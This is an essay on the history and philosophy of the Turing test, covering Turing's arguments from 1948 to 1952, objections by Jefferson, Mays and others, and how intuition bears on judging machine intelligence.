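# Is the Turing test a reliable criterion of machine intelligence? Arguments, evidence and the role of intuition since 1950

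## The question, the game and what counts as an intuition

The Turing test is a way of judging whether a machine is intelligent by whether it can pass for a human being in typed conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, and philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it ever since. Until recently no machine came near passing, so they argued about imagined ones. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments in which people chatted with a person and a language model (a program that produces text after training on very large amounts of it). One of the models tested, which had been told to play a particular character, was picked as the human more often than the actual human was. People still disagree about what such a result shows about the model, and their answers depend to an unusual degree on what seems obvious to them.

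"Intelligence" in this debate means the capacity to think, and has little to do with being clever. Turing used "think" and "be intelligent" as if they were synonyms, as the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2004) points out, and most later authors have done the same. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) similarly argues that the test aims at the ordinary intelligence of most people, so a machine does not have to be a genius to pass.

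### The game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called his proposal the imitation game. The standard form has three players. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, known only as X and Y. The interrogator can ask about almost any subject and must say at the end which witness is the person. The human witness tries to help the interrogator. The machine may lie, for example by denying that it is a computer, or by pausing for a long time over a sum and then getting it wrong. Because the interrogator has to choose, blind guessing is right half the time. The natural score is the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. A win rate of 50% means that interrogators cannot tell the two apart. In the San Diego experiments, the interrogator saw both conversations on a split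 screen and had five minutes, or fifteen in a separate replication.

Turing described a two-party version in a BBC radio discussion in 1952. Each member of a jury questions a single hidden witness, who may be a machine or a person, on any subject and gives a verdict on that witness alone. Turing wanted some of the witnesses to be real people because, as Proudfoot (2024) explains in *The Turing Test*, jurors who dreaded the embarrassment of being fooled by a machine might otherwise say "machine" every time. The judge's task also differs slightly between the two versions, because a juror in the two-party game compares the witness with their own idea of what a person would say, rather than with an actual person answering at the same moment.

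### Two claims that people run together

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes two claims about the game and criticizes many discussions for blurring them. The Turing Test Claim is that passing the game would be a good sign of intelligence, and the Thinking Machine Claim is that a suitably programmed computer could pass it. The claims are independent, since someone can expect machines to pass and deny that this would show anything about thought. The cognitive scientist Robert French holds roughly the opposite view, that passing would settle the matter but that computers are unlikely to manage it. Language models have made the Thinking Machine Claim hard to resist, at least for short conversations, so the dispute is now about the Turing Test Claim.

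*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) sets out the reasoning behind the Turing Test Claim in two steps. If something passes the test, it produces sensible verbal responses to whatever people say to it. If something produces sensible verbal responses, it is intelligent. So whatever passes is intelligent. Hardly anyone disputes the first step, which comes close to defining a pass, but many dispute the second. Shieber's earlier introduction compares the test to finding out whether a rod is a metre long by laying it against something that is a metre long and seeing whether you can tell them apart. That works because everybody agrees that length is the property to compare. The imitation game compares conversation, and the two sides disagree about whether that is the right property for judging intelligence.

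### Four strengths of the claim

"A good sign" can mean several things, and a good deal of the literature consists of objections to one meaning that leave the others standing. In descending order of strength:

1. Passing defines intelligence. A thing is intelligent if and only if it can pass.
2. Passing is logically sufficient. Nothing could possibly pass without being intelligent.
3. Passing is sufficient given how the world works. Nothing that anyone could really build would pass without being intelligent.
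4. Passing is evidence. It makes it more likely, perhaps very much more likely, that the thing is intelligent.

An intelligent thing that could not pass the test would refute the definition, and so would an unintelligent thing that could. Neither needs to exist, only to be possible, because a definition of intelligence would have to hold in every possible world. If "bachelor" means an unmarried man of marriageable age, for example, then no possible world contains a married bachelor. The philosopher Jack Copeland makes this comparison in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, where he argues that Turing never offered a definition. Turing's own word was "criterion", and IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* recounts that he told listeners in the 1952 broadcast that he did not want to give a definition of thinking. The philosopher Ned Block, Turing's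 biographer Andrew Hodges and French have all nevertheless described the test as a definition.

One imaginable thing that passes the Turing test without intelligence would refute the claim that passing is logically sufficient for intelligence, whereas an intelligent thing that fails would not. The famous candidate is Block's look-up machine, which stores a reply for every possible conversation of a given length. Shieber has a cruder one, a machine that hits keys at random. With 27 keys, its chance of typing any particular reply of a hundred characters is about one in 10<sup>143</sup>, and a whole conversation is far less likely. But if the machine could pass by luck, however small the chance, and would not be thinking when it did, then passing does not guarantee thought.

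Neither the look-up machine nor the random typist threatens the claim about how the world works, because the look-up machine's table would be impossibly large and the typist in practice never passes. Copeland takes Turing to have needed only the claim that whatever plays the game satisfactorily in the actual world thinks. To refute it, a critic has to produce a real machine that passes without thinking, or show how to build one. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which is friendly to the test, concedes that physics may rule out one kind of fake and leave room for others that nobody has thought of. The question now matters most for language models, which might be such fakes.

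<br>

The evidential claim is the hardest to refute because it allows exceptions. To refute it, one would have to show that machines without intelligence pass about as often as machines with it. Suppose you think there is one chance in ten that a certain machine is intelligent, and that an intelligent machine is twenty times as likely to pass as an unintelligent one. If it passes, the odds move from 1:9 to 20:9, and you should now give it about a 69% chance of being intelligent. This calculation already allows for the occasional unintelligent machine that passes. New facts can also undo the conclusion. The philosopher James Moor imagined learning that a person had worked the machine by remote control. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* observes that any reading of the test that doesn't treat passing as logically sufficient for intelligence lets its defender admit that a look-up machine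 would pass and still deny that it would be intelligent.

### Why failing proves nothing

Passing the test might be sufficient for intelligence without being necessary, even if plenty of intelligent things fail. Copeland illustrates the distinction with breathing. Anyone who breathes spontaneously is alive, but a patient on a ventilator may be alive without doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a machine whose moral principles forbid it to lie. It would lose every game in which the interrogator asked whether it was a machine.

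Complaints that the test is unfair to machines therefore do not count against the Turing Test Claim, unless someone takes it as a definition. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, objects that the test discourages intelligent behaviour that is inhuman, such as doing complicated sums quickly and correctly. Turing had raised much the same point. A man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and machines might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a man does. He thought the objection very strong, but replied that if a machine can nevertheless play the game well, "we need not be troubled by this objection". A similar answer applies to French's charge that the test detects only "culturally-oriented intelligence", since whatever has that kind of intelligence is intelligent. The complaints are good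 reasons not to make the test the goal of AI research, but they give no reason to doubt that a machine that passes is intelligent.

### What "reliable" means

A false positive, a machine that passes without being intelligent, counts against the claim. A reliable test yields few false positives under stated conditions, and those conditions matter as much as the score. Turing left most of them open. Proudfoot notes that Turing set no duration and no number of games, and that commentators still disagree about the scoring. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, which amounts to a win rate of at least 30% for the machine. Many people have treated that figure as the pass mark, though he offered it as a prediction about the progress of computing.

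The length of a game matters because a short chat leaves little room for hard questions. The number of games matters because a machine can win a few by luck. A machine that wins one game in five on average will still win at least three out of five about 6% of the time, but its chance of winning at least half of a hundred games is less than one in a billion. The choice of judges matters too, and playing more games can't make up for judges who are easily fooled. ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, impressed people who were not on their guard. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Turing's interrogator knows one of the witnesses is a machine and is trying to identify it, which makes the test much harder to pass. But if some trick works on nearly every judge, a thousand games with such judges will only give a more precise measure of how well the trick works.

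Counting the Turing test's false positives requires some other way of telling which of the machines that pass are intelligent. Such a check exists for a thermometer or a pregnancy test, but there is no agreed one for thought in machines, so people on both sides tend to rely on what seems right to them.

### Intuitions and where they enter

Philosophers call a judgement of that sort an intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) describes intuitions as states in which a proposition seems true, for example that a person would survive having their brain transplanted into a new body. This seems true without any conscious inference, and it can go on seeming true to someone who believes otherwise, much as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you have measured them.

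Philosophers usually use intuitions to test general principles against cases. For a long time many philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described a man, Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief was justified and true, yet it seems plain that he did not know it, and this intuition counts against the principle. An intuition that agrees with a principle counts in its favour. Both kinds of evidence are provisional. Faced with a counterexample, someone who holds the principle can amend it or try to explain why our intuition about the case is mistaken.

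Philosophers disagree about how much weight intuitions deserve. Some sceptics object that nobody can check them against an independent source. Defenders answer that the same demand, applied consistently, would discredit eyesight and memory, which we also cannot check without relying on some further source. Others, including Timothy Williamson and Herman Cappelen, deny that philosophers rely on intuitions in this way.

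Intuition enters the argument over the Turing test in four places. The most familiar is the feeling that anything that talks well must be able to think. Daniel Dennett, the test's best-known philosophical defender, wrote in his foreword to Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008) that anything that could pass "would be a thinker for sure, wouldn't it?" Shieber explains the feeling by comparing fluency in Italian with having a cold. If Pietro has chatted with you for an hour in perfect Italian, it is silly to say that he is only faking fluency, because speaking like that is what fluency is. But a boy can fake a cold to get out of school, because a cold has a hidden cause, a germ. People who accept the test think of intelligence as something like fluency, and those who reject it think of it as something like a cold.

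The opposing intuition is about imagined machines. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of computer science, wrote in 1956 that a machine that only looked up its answers would satisfy the test without matching "our usual intuitive concept of thinking". John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man follows rules for handling Chinese symbols he does not understand, draws on a similar reaction. Many people are drawn to both intuitions, which is a large part of why the dispute has lasted.

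A judge in an actual game has a different kind of hunch, a feeling after a few minutes that one of the witnesses is human. This is closer to the hunch of an experienced nurse or firefighter, which the encyclopedia's entry on intuition sets aside. The judge's hunch has a great advantage over the philosophers' kind, because the experimenter knows who the witness was and can mark the judge right or wrong. But this shows only whether the judge can spot a machine, and someone who does that perfectly may still be a poor judge of which machines think.

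The remaining place where intuition enters is the concept of intelligence itself. In 1948 Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", holding that whether a machine thinks depends as much on the people who deal with it as on its own properties. Proudfoot builds on this to give a response-dependent reading of the test, on which being intelligent depends partly on how suitable observers respond, much as being red depends partly on how things look to people with normal sight. If that is right, a suitable judge's reaction is both evidence that a machine is intelligent and part of what makes it intelligent. An inquiry that set aside every human reaction to find the real intelligence underneath would then exclude part of what it was looking for.

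## What Turing argued and what he left unproved, 1948 to 1952

Turing's first imitation game was a game of chess. He described it at the end of "Intelligent Machinery", a report he wrote in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory in London, and *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) quotes the passage in full. The game uses a "paper machine", a set of rules for choosing moves that a person can follow by hand. One player, C, plays against an opponent in another room, who is either A, choosing his own moves, or B, following the rules. A and C are both "rather poor" players. Turing wrote that C might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he was facing, and that he had done a less tidy version of the experiment himself.

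He did not explain why the players should be poor. Temtsin and Bartneck point out that weak players rely more on searching through possible moves, as the rules do, whereas strong players recognize familiar positions. They read the game as a test of whether a person who concentrates on a narrow task comes to behave like a machine. A more practical explanation also fits. The rules produced only a "not very bad" game, so a good human player would have stood out at once, and a good C might have noticed mechanical habits that a weak one would miss. Either way, how hard it is for C to tell the human from the rules depends on C as well as on the rules, and it is evidence of intelligence only if we already think that chess requires intelligence. Turing knew that the observer mattered, and in the same report he called intelligence an "emotional concept".

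By 1950 Turing had dropped chess for conversation. In his 1948 report he had called learning languages the most human of the activities a machine might attempt, but he set it aside because it seemed to need sense organs and the ability to move about. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, traces Turing's change of mind to his arguments with colleagues in 1949. That June the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture called "The Mind of Mechanical Man", in which he repeated Descartes's remark that a parrot never uses words to express its own thoughts and named speech as what separates people from other animals. By Gonçalves's account, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi then dismissed chess at a seminar in Manchester in October because anyone can write down its rules. Turing marked the Descartes passage in his copy of Jefferson's lecture. He never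 wrote that these arguments were why he chose conversation, so the explanation is an inference, but it would explain why so much of the 1950 paper answers Jefferson by name.

### A man, a woman and a machine

The 1950 paper opens with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions them in writing and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. If the interrogator asks about hair, the man might answer that his is shingled and about nine inches long. Turing then supposes that a machine takes the man's place, and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. He offers this question as the replacement for "Can machines think?"

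Taken literally, the game now requires the machine to pass for a woman, and some scholars believe that Turing meant this. Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, thinks it unlikely. Later in the paper Turing gives the woman's part to a man, and in 1952 he said that the machine had to pretend to be a man. Copeland thinks the first game is there to set the score a machine has to reach. If men posing as women fool interrogators in 35 games out of a hundred, a machine that fools them equally often meets the standard. A machine can therefore succeed with a win rate below 50%, because the standard allows for how hard it is to win against somebody who is telling the truth.

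The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the test also concludes that Turing wanted the machine to pass for a human of either sex. It cites Moor's argument that a game in which both players pose as women would, if anything, be a worse test.

### Why the game should replace the question

Turing began by declining to define "machine" and "think". He wrote that if we looked for their meaning in common usage, we would end up answering the question "Can machines think?" with a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. He later called that question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he still had to show that his new question was a fair substitute for it.

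One of his reasons is that typed conversation hides a machine's looks, voice and strength, which have nothing to do with whether it thinks. The game therefore compares the witnesses only on their answers. Turing did not want to penalize a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. In the 1952 broadcast he added that it does not matter that the brain has the consistency of cold porridge.

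The examples are well chosen, but the conclusion follows only if nothing else that typing hides matters either. Jefferson had argued that something does, because nerve impulses are partly chemical and depend on continuously varying quantities, whereas a digital computer jumps between separate states. Turing replied that a digital computer could imitate a differential analyser, a calculating device that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact answers. The computer can't predict exactly which answer the analyser will give for pi, but it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable odds for each, and an interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the two apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the Turing test questions whether this is the right kind of reply, since if real thought needs a continuous machine, a digital computer that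 passes the test only shows that the test is no good. Turing had shown that the game can't detect the difference Jefferson cared about, but not that the difference is unimportant.

Another reason is that an interrogator can ask about almost any field of human endeavour, so a machine with one clever trick will soon meet a question that the trick does not cover. Turing's specimen questions run from poetry to arithmetic to a chess problem. The witness takes thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not point this out, but it is the sort of slip a person might make. The witness can also decline a question, which is a weakness of the game. When the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the witness says that it never could write poetry. Plenty of people would say the same, so the interrogator has learned nothing about whether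 the witness can write a sonnet. The range of the game therefore depends on the interrogator having enough time to notice when a witness is dodging everything.

Turing's best reason is a comparison with oral examinations, which he called by their university name, *viva voce*. Without its third player, he wrote, the imitation game is already a common way of finding out whether someone really understands a thing or has learned it "parrot fashion". The argument goes like this:

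1. An oral examination can tell a candidate who understands a subject from one who has learned the answers by heart.
2. It does this by following up each answer with a question that the candidate could not have prepared for.
3. An interrogator can question a machine in the same way.
4. So if a machine's answers stay good under this treatment, the machine understands what it is talking about.

He illustrates this with an imaginary examination of a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan, which takes some grasp of metre. When the interrogator says that "a winter's day" would scan, the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. This answer takes knowledge of what people find flattering. The interrogator then asks whether Mr Pickwick,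 the jolly hero of Dickens's novel, reminds the machine of Christmas, and it says that he does, in a way. The interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would surely not mind the comparison. The machine says that the interrogator can't be serious, since "a winter's day" means a typical one, and Christmas is special. To answer this way, it has to see that a phrase can exclude something that literally falls under it, and that the interrogator is teasing.

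Jefferson had said that a machine might "artificially signal" feelings by "an easy contrivance", which Turing took to mean something like a gramophone record of a sonnet with a switch to turn it on. A recording could not give sustained answers like these, so Turing thought that Jefferson could not call them an easy contrivance. He added that he did not know whether Jefferson would still call them artificial signalling.

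That caution leaves a gap between the third step of the argument and the fourth. An oral examination works on people because students can in practice answer only from understanding or from memory, so an examiner who rules out memory can infer understanding. Even a student who crammed can think, so no examiner has ever had to use the method to find out whether a candidate thinks at all. A machine may have other ways of producing good answers that involve neither rote learning nor understanding, and Turing gave no argument to rule this out.

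### Jefferson's sonnet and the polite convention

Jefferson would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and "not only write it but know that it had written it". No mechanism, he said, could feel grief when its valves fused or be charmed by sex. Turing called this the argument from consciousness and saw that it threatened the test, because a machine might satisfy every interrogator without thinking or feeling anything.

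Turing's reply is the most famous argument in the paper. He wrote it in a few sentences, and it helps to separate the steps, the last two of which he mostly left to the reader:

1. Suppose that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking.
2. By the same reasoning, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person.
3. Then each of us can be sure only of our own mind. This is solipsism, and hardly anyone is willing to accept it. We normally follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".
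4. So we must allow some evidence of thought that falls short of being the thinker.
5. The evidence we accept in other people is what they do, and above all what they say.
6. A machine that talks as well as a person provides the same evidence, so the convention should cover it too.

Philosophers call the difficulty behind the second and third steps the problem of other minds. Turing had no solution to it, but he used it to show that anyone who demands certainty about machines demands more than anyone has about their own family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply effective, and it is hard to fault as an answer to a demand for certainty.

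The fifth step is much weaker. We extend the convention to people before they speak. You assume a stranger asleep on a train has a mind because the stranger has a body and brain like yours and was born and grew up much as you did, and you know from your own case that such a creature thinks. Talk is only one of many likenesses between you and other people, and a talking machine may share none of the others.

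A defender of Turing could reply that we never check these other likenesses in people. Proudfoot, writing in IEEE Spectrum, takes his central message to be that we shouldn't set the bar higher for computers than for people, whose brains we don't put under a microscope before we decide that they think. But we can assume something is there without checking, as we assume that a passing car has an engine without looking under the bonnet. A better test is a case in which some of the likenesses are present and others are missing. If a surgeon opened your oldest friend's head and found something that was plainly not a human brain, you would be astonished, but you probably would not conclude that your friend had never had a thought. If so, years of conversation and shared life can be strong evidence of thought even without the usual body. This result is limited because it rests on an intuition about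 a made-up case, which some people may not share, and because the friend has done much more than type.

The likenesses change the starting point. Evidence of the strength imagined earlier, which raised the probability of intelligence from 10% to about 69%, raises a probability of one in a thousand only to about 2%. We start close to certain that a person is intelligent, so we hardly need the conversation as evidence, whereas nearly all our confidence in a machine's intelligence has to come from it. People who start from different probabilities can therefore watch the same game and reasonably reach very different conclusions. Turing's argument shows that everyone must count the conversation as evidence, but it cannot settle how likely they should have thought machine intelligence beforehand.

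The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on the Turing test also finds ideas in Jefferson's lecture that the charge of solipsism does not answer, including that a mind must be aware of itself and that intellect can't exist apart from desires and emotions. The entry suggests that Turing could comfortably accept both, since he could say that a machine able to pass would have self-awareness, desires and emotions too. He did hint in his broadcasts that emotions might arise in a machine as a by-product of genuine teaching. But if thinking requires feeling and a machine could pass without any, the test would produce a false positive, and Turing's 1950 paper contains no argument against that possibility. Turing granted that there was a mystery about consciousness but did not think we needed to solve it before answering his question.

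### Explaining the opponents away

Turing argued against his opponents' conclusions and also offered explanations of why those conclusions seemed so obvious to them. Philosophers today would call these explanations debunking. If a belief comes from a source that would have produced it whether or not it was true, the fact that people hold it is no evidence for it.

Turing's main explanation is of why people claim that a machine will never be kind, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream or do something really new. He wrote that people rarely support such claims, and he thought the claims came from unconscious generalization. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, finds that they are ugly, do one narrow job each and are useless for anything slightly different, and concludes that machines are like that by nature. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody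 speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed most of the limitations to small storage capacity, since until shortly before he wrote, a machine that could store even a thousand digits was very rare.

He detected pride as well, writing that we like to believe humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and that intellectual people feel this most strongly because they value thinking more highly than others do. He found the same feeling behind the appeal to Gödel's theorem, which shows that any sufficiently powerful consistent logical system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Related results show that for any given computer there are questions it can't answer correctly. We feel superior when a machine fails on such a question, and Turing accepted that the feeling was genuine. But he replied that we often give wrong answers ourselves, that nobody has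 proved human beings are free of such limits, and that each victory is over only one machine.

Turing's remaining explanation is that people stop being impressed once you describe how a machine might do one of the supposedly impossible things. Whatever the method is, it must be mechanical, so it strikes them as "rather base". Every machine works by some mechanical method, so this reaction could discredit even a machine that really thought, and it is therefore worthless as evidence about a particular machine. It would also apply to us if anyone ever found out how our brains work.

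The same criticisms can be applied to Turing's side. Before computers, every fluent talker people had met was a human being who thought. People who feel sure that whatever talks well must think may also be generalizing from a narrow sample, as the English children did. They may have motives too, since someone who spends his days building and programming computers has reasons to like the idea that they might think. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, a fellow logician, remembered him reading parts of the paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle, and described it as "propaganda" more than as a contribution to philosophy.

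Turing has one advantage in this exchange. His opponents said that no machine would ever do certain things, and a sample of crude machines can't support a claim about every machine that anyone might build. He could tell them to wait and see. But waiting can only settle what machines can do, not whether talking well is a sign of thought. On that question, his own intuition is as open to debunking as theirs.

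### Proof, conjecture and forecast

After answering nine objections, Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and said that if he had, he would not have taken such pains over the fallacies in contrary views. He then offered two analogies. He suggested that most minds are like an atomic pile below critical size, where an idea from outside causes a brief disturbance and dies away. In the few above it, one idea sets off a whole theory, so perhaps a machine could be above it too. He also compared the mind to an onion. We explain one operation of the brain mechanically and peel it off as not being the real mind, then do the same to the next, and may find nothing in the middle. He called these "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not claim that they were convincing arguments.

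Turing also thought that conjectures do no harm as long as an author makes clear which claims are conjectures and which are proved facts. He had proved that one digital computer, given enough storage and time and the right program, can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of separate states. He believed that the nervous system is certainly not such a machine, so the proof does not cover people. He only conjectured that a computer could imitate a person well enough for the game. In a letter to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley in about June 1951, which Gonçalves prints, he admitted that this might take more storage than we shall ever have, or that we might have the storage and never find the program. He also wrongly treated telepathy as a fact, writing that the statistical evidence for it was overwhelming and proposing to put the players in a "telepathy-proof room".

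Turing neither proved that success in the imitation game would be a sign of thought nor offered this as a conjecture for future research to test. He defended it by arguing that the game sets aside physical abilities, that its questions can cover almost any subject, and that it resembles an oral examination. Otherwise, he hoped his critics would find it more acceptable than solipsism.

Turing's 70% forecast is one of his conjectures. It appears where he sets out his own beliefs, before he turns to the objections. He guessed that playing the game that well would take about a billion binary digits of storage, roughly half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, he calculated that sixty people could write the program in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He found this too slow, so he proposed to build a machine with the mind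 of a child and educate it. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. That experiment would have tested whether a machine could do well in the game, but not whether doing well shows thought.

Turing's remarks two years later make it even harder to treat the number as a pass mark. In January 1952 he discussed the subject on BBC radio with Jefferson, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and Max Newman, the mathematician who had brought him to Manchester. The script, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), is printed in *The Essential Turing* (2004), Copeland's edition of Turing's main papers. In this version of the test, the machine faced a jury of people who were not experts on machines, and it would pass if it took in "a considerable proportion"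 of them. Turing did not give a percentage. Newman supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed that it would be at least a hundred years.

Turing seems to have been forecasting two different things, a modest score in a short game by about 2000 and a serious challenge in an unrestricted game no earlier than 2052. If fooling people 30% of the time for five minutes counted as passing, he would have doubled his estimate in less than two years without mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry likewise treats the length of the game and the required score as adjustable settings. On that view, the test could be a good one even if Turing was badly wrong about when a machine would pass at any particular setting.

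### Definition, criterion or thought experiment

Readers have never agreed on what kind of proposal this was. The case for reading it as a definition is stronger than critics of that reading usually allow. Turing dismissed the original question, "Can machines think?", as meaningless and said that new questions would replace it. If the original question is meaningless, success in the game does not seem to be evidence of anything further, and the game looks like a new definition of "think".

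The rest of the text counts against this reading. As Copeland argues, Turing's admission that a thinking machine might lose the game makes no sense if thinking is simply success in the game. Turing also wrote, at the start of his replies to objections, that we cannot altogether abandon the original form of the problem, since people will disagree about whether the substitution is appropriate. In 1952 he was more cautious still, proposing to call machines that passed "Grade A" so as not to beg the question whether they thought. He said that his question was not the same as "Do machines think?" but near enough for the purpose. The word "criterion" fits these passages best. On that reading, his remark that the original question is meaningless was an exaggeration, and he went on discussing that question for years.

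Gonçalves thinks that both readings take the test too literally. In his doctoral thesis, *Machines will think* (2020), he concluded that Turing can only have meant the game as a thought experiment, and his 2024 article sets out the evidence. Turing never specified a controlled experiment. He moved between four versions of the game, with a man and a woman, a machine and a woman, two machines, and a machine and a man. He also anticipated the question of why we should not try the experiment straight away, and answered that he was asking whether there are *imaginable* computers that would do well. Gonçalves compares this with a method described by the physicist Ernst Mach, in which you vary the conditions of a thought experiment bit by bit and see whether your expectations change. A stone still falls when it is dropped from higher up, and at no height does it seem likely to stop, so you come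 to think of the moon as falling too. Law (2024), in *Bernardo Gonçalves, The Turing Test Argument*, a review of Gonçalves's 2023 book, accepts the historical case and finds the account of the quarrels with Hartree, Polanyi and Jefferson perhaps the most important part of the book. Douglas Hartree, a physicist, had insisted that computers can do only what their operators tell them. According to RPI's *Common Understanding of Turing Test Misses the Mark* (2021), the philosopher Bram van Heuveln also takes the test to be mainly a thought experiment, meant to make us think twice about dismissing machines.

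Reading the test as a thought experiment explains the looseness of the 1950 paper better than any other reading, but it can't be a complete account. Turing had tried the chess game with real players, and in 1952 he put real people among the jury's witnesses, a precaution that matters only if somebody might run the test. Gonçalves claims that nobody has ever seen a practical Turing test, partly because Turing called it cheating to build the intended behaviour into a machine in advance. Yet Turing also allowed a machine "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) treats the thought experiment and the practical test as compatible, since a thought experiment often prepares the way for a physical one, and building the machines would realize what Turing had imagined.

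If Turing was running a thought experiment, he too was relying on intuitions about imagined cases, and we can ask whether his cases support him. Gonçalves treats two of the four versions of the game as settled from the start, since everybody knows that a man can sometimes pass for a woman in a parlour game, and Turing had proved that one computer can imitate another. But success seems to mean something different in each. A man who fools every interrogator has not become a woman, whereas a computer that perfectly imitates another computer's multiplication really is multiplying. Turing needs thinking to be like multiplying, so that imitating it perfectly amounts to doing it, and none of his four versions shows that it is.

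## Definition, criterion or evidence: the debate from 1950 to 1978

Some early critics accused Turing of redefining "think" so that imitation would count as thinking. One was Wolfe Mays, a philosopher at Manchester, where Turing also worked. In *Can Machines Think?*, Mays (1952) treated the imitation game as a behaviourist definition of thinking, as many readers have since.

Behaviourism is the view that having a mind, or being intelligent, is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave. For a strict behaviourist, to be in pain is to wince, complain and seek relief, or to be disposed to. The view was in fashion when Turing wrote, and Mays felt obliged to confess, as a kind of heresy, that he still believed in private psychological events. Psychologists also liked operational definitions, which explain a term by giving a procedure for measuring it. Turing had called "Can machines think?"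 meaningless and replaced it with a procedure in which the interrogator sees only what the witnesses type, so people understandably took him for a behaviourist.

Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, thinks those who read Turing as a behaviourist were wrong from the start. The game records whether the interrogator guesses wrongly, which is a poor measure of the machine's behaviour because the interrogator may be gullible. A behaviourist would also not need a hidden human rival or lying, and could simply give the machine a set of mental tasks. These are good reasons to doubt that Turing was a typical behaviourist, though they don't rule it out. Nobody can list all the tasks that make up an ordinary conversation, but most people notice when a reply makes no sense, so even a behaviourist might prefer an interrogator to a list.

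### What Mays objected

Mays objected that Turing had changed the subject. If "thinks" only means "does well in the game", a thinking machine need not surprise anyone, but we learn nothing about thinking in the ordinary sense. Mays looked up "machine" in the Oxford English Dictionary, which contrasted it with a being that has life, consciousness and will, and concluded that "machines can think" sounds absurd partly because of how we define machines. He suggested calling a device that behaves like a person but has no inner life a "robot", just as we would want a new name for a vehicle halfway between a car and a motorcycle. His appeal to the dictionary is a weak objection to Turing, who had refused to let common usage decide the question. Dictionary definitions reflect people's beliefs about the machines they have seen, and Turing thought those were a poor sample of possible machines.

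Mays had a better argument about causes. Jefferson had asked for a sonnet written *because of* thoughts and emotions. Mays argued that a machine's sonnet, and its good answers about the sonnet, do not show that thoughts and emotions produced them, since a bank of relays or a regiment of monkeys at typewriters might have done so. He imagined a machine that could do intelligence tests much faster than children, and expected that nobody would seriously call it intelligent. What matters, he wrote, is "not what it does, but how it does it". A man who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin in the racing page gets the right answer without exercising any judgement.

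Mays rejected the choice Turing offered Jefferson between solipsism and the imitation game, because someone can be directly aware of their own mind and still know about other minds indirectly. Jefferson could therefore believe that his colleagues think without accepting the game as a definition of thinking. Mays is right about this, but he doesn't say what the indirect knowledge rests on, and it must rest partly on what the colleagues say.

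Mays also pointed out an inconsistency in Turing's language. Turing had redefined "think" but went on writing about machines that obey orders, receive punishments and rewards, and deliberately make mistakes, without redefining any of those words. Mays said this made him picture someone with a calculating machine on his knee, scolding it.

The most useful part of Mays's paper is about how behaviour and mind are connected. You can say without contradiction that your tooth hurts even though the dentist finds nothing wrong with it. So "my tooth hurts" can't mean the same as any statement about the tooth, and Mays thought it can't mean the same as a statement about behaviour either. He compared the case with middle C, which physicists could identify with 256 vibrations a second only because people could already recognize the note by ear and detect the vibration without listening to it. We know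 anger or pain from having it, but we can't say exactly which behaviour goes with it. Mays concluded that behaviour makes a state of mind probable but never guarantees it.

This conclusion rules out a behaviourist definition, but if behaviour makes a mind probable in people, a critic has to explain why it should not do so in a machine. Mays could answer that people can match their own feelings with their own behaviour, and that nobody has ever done this for a machine. He did not develop the point, and no philosopher built a full defence of the test on probability for another 24 years.

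### A dictionary of answers

In 1956, in the preface to *Automata Studies*, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy found a different fault with the supposed definition. They liked that it was operational, but worried that somebody could in principle design a machine with a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses (Copeland reprints the passage in his introduction to Turing's paper). The machine would look up the whole conversation so far, including the latest message, in a "dictionary" and type the reply it found there. It would need the whole conversation because the right answer to "Why?" depends on what came before. If the dictionary covered every conversation that could fit into the time allowed, no interrogator could expose the machine, even though it only looked up replies.

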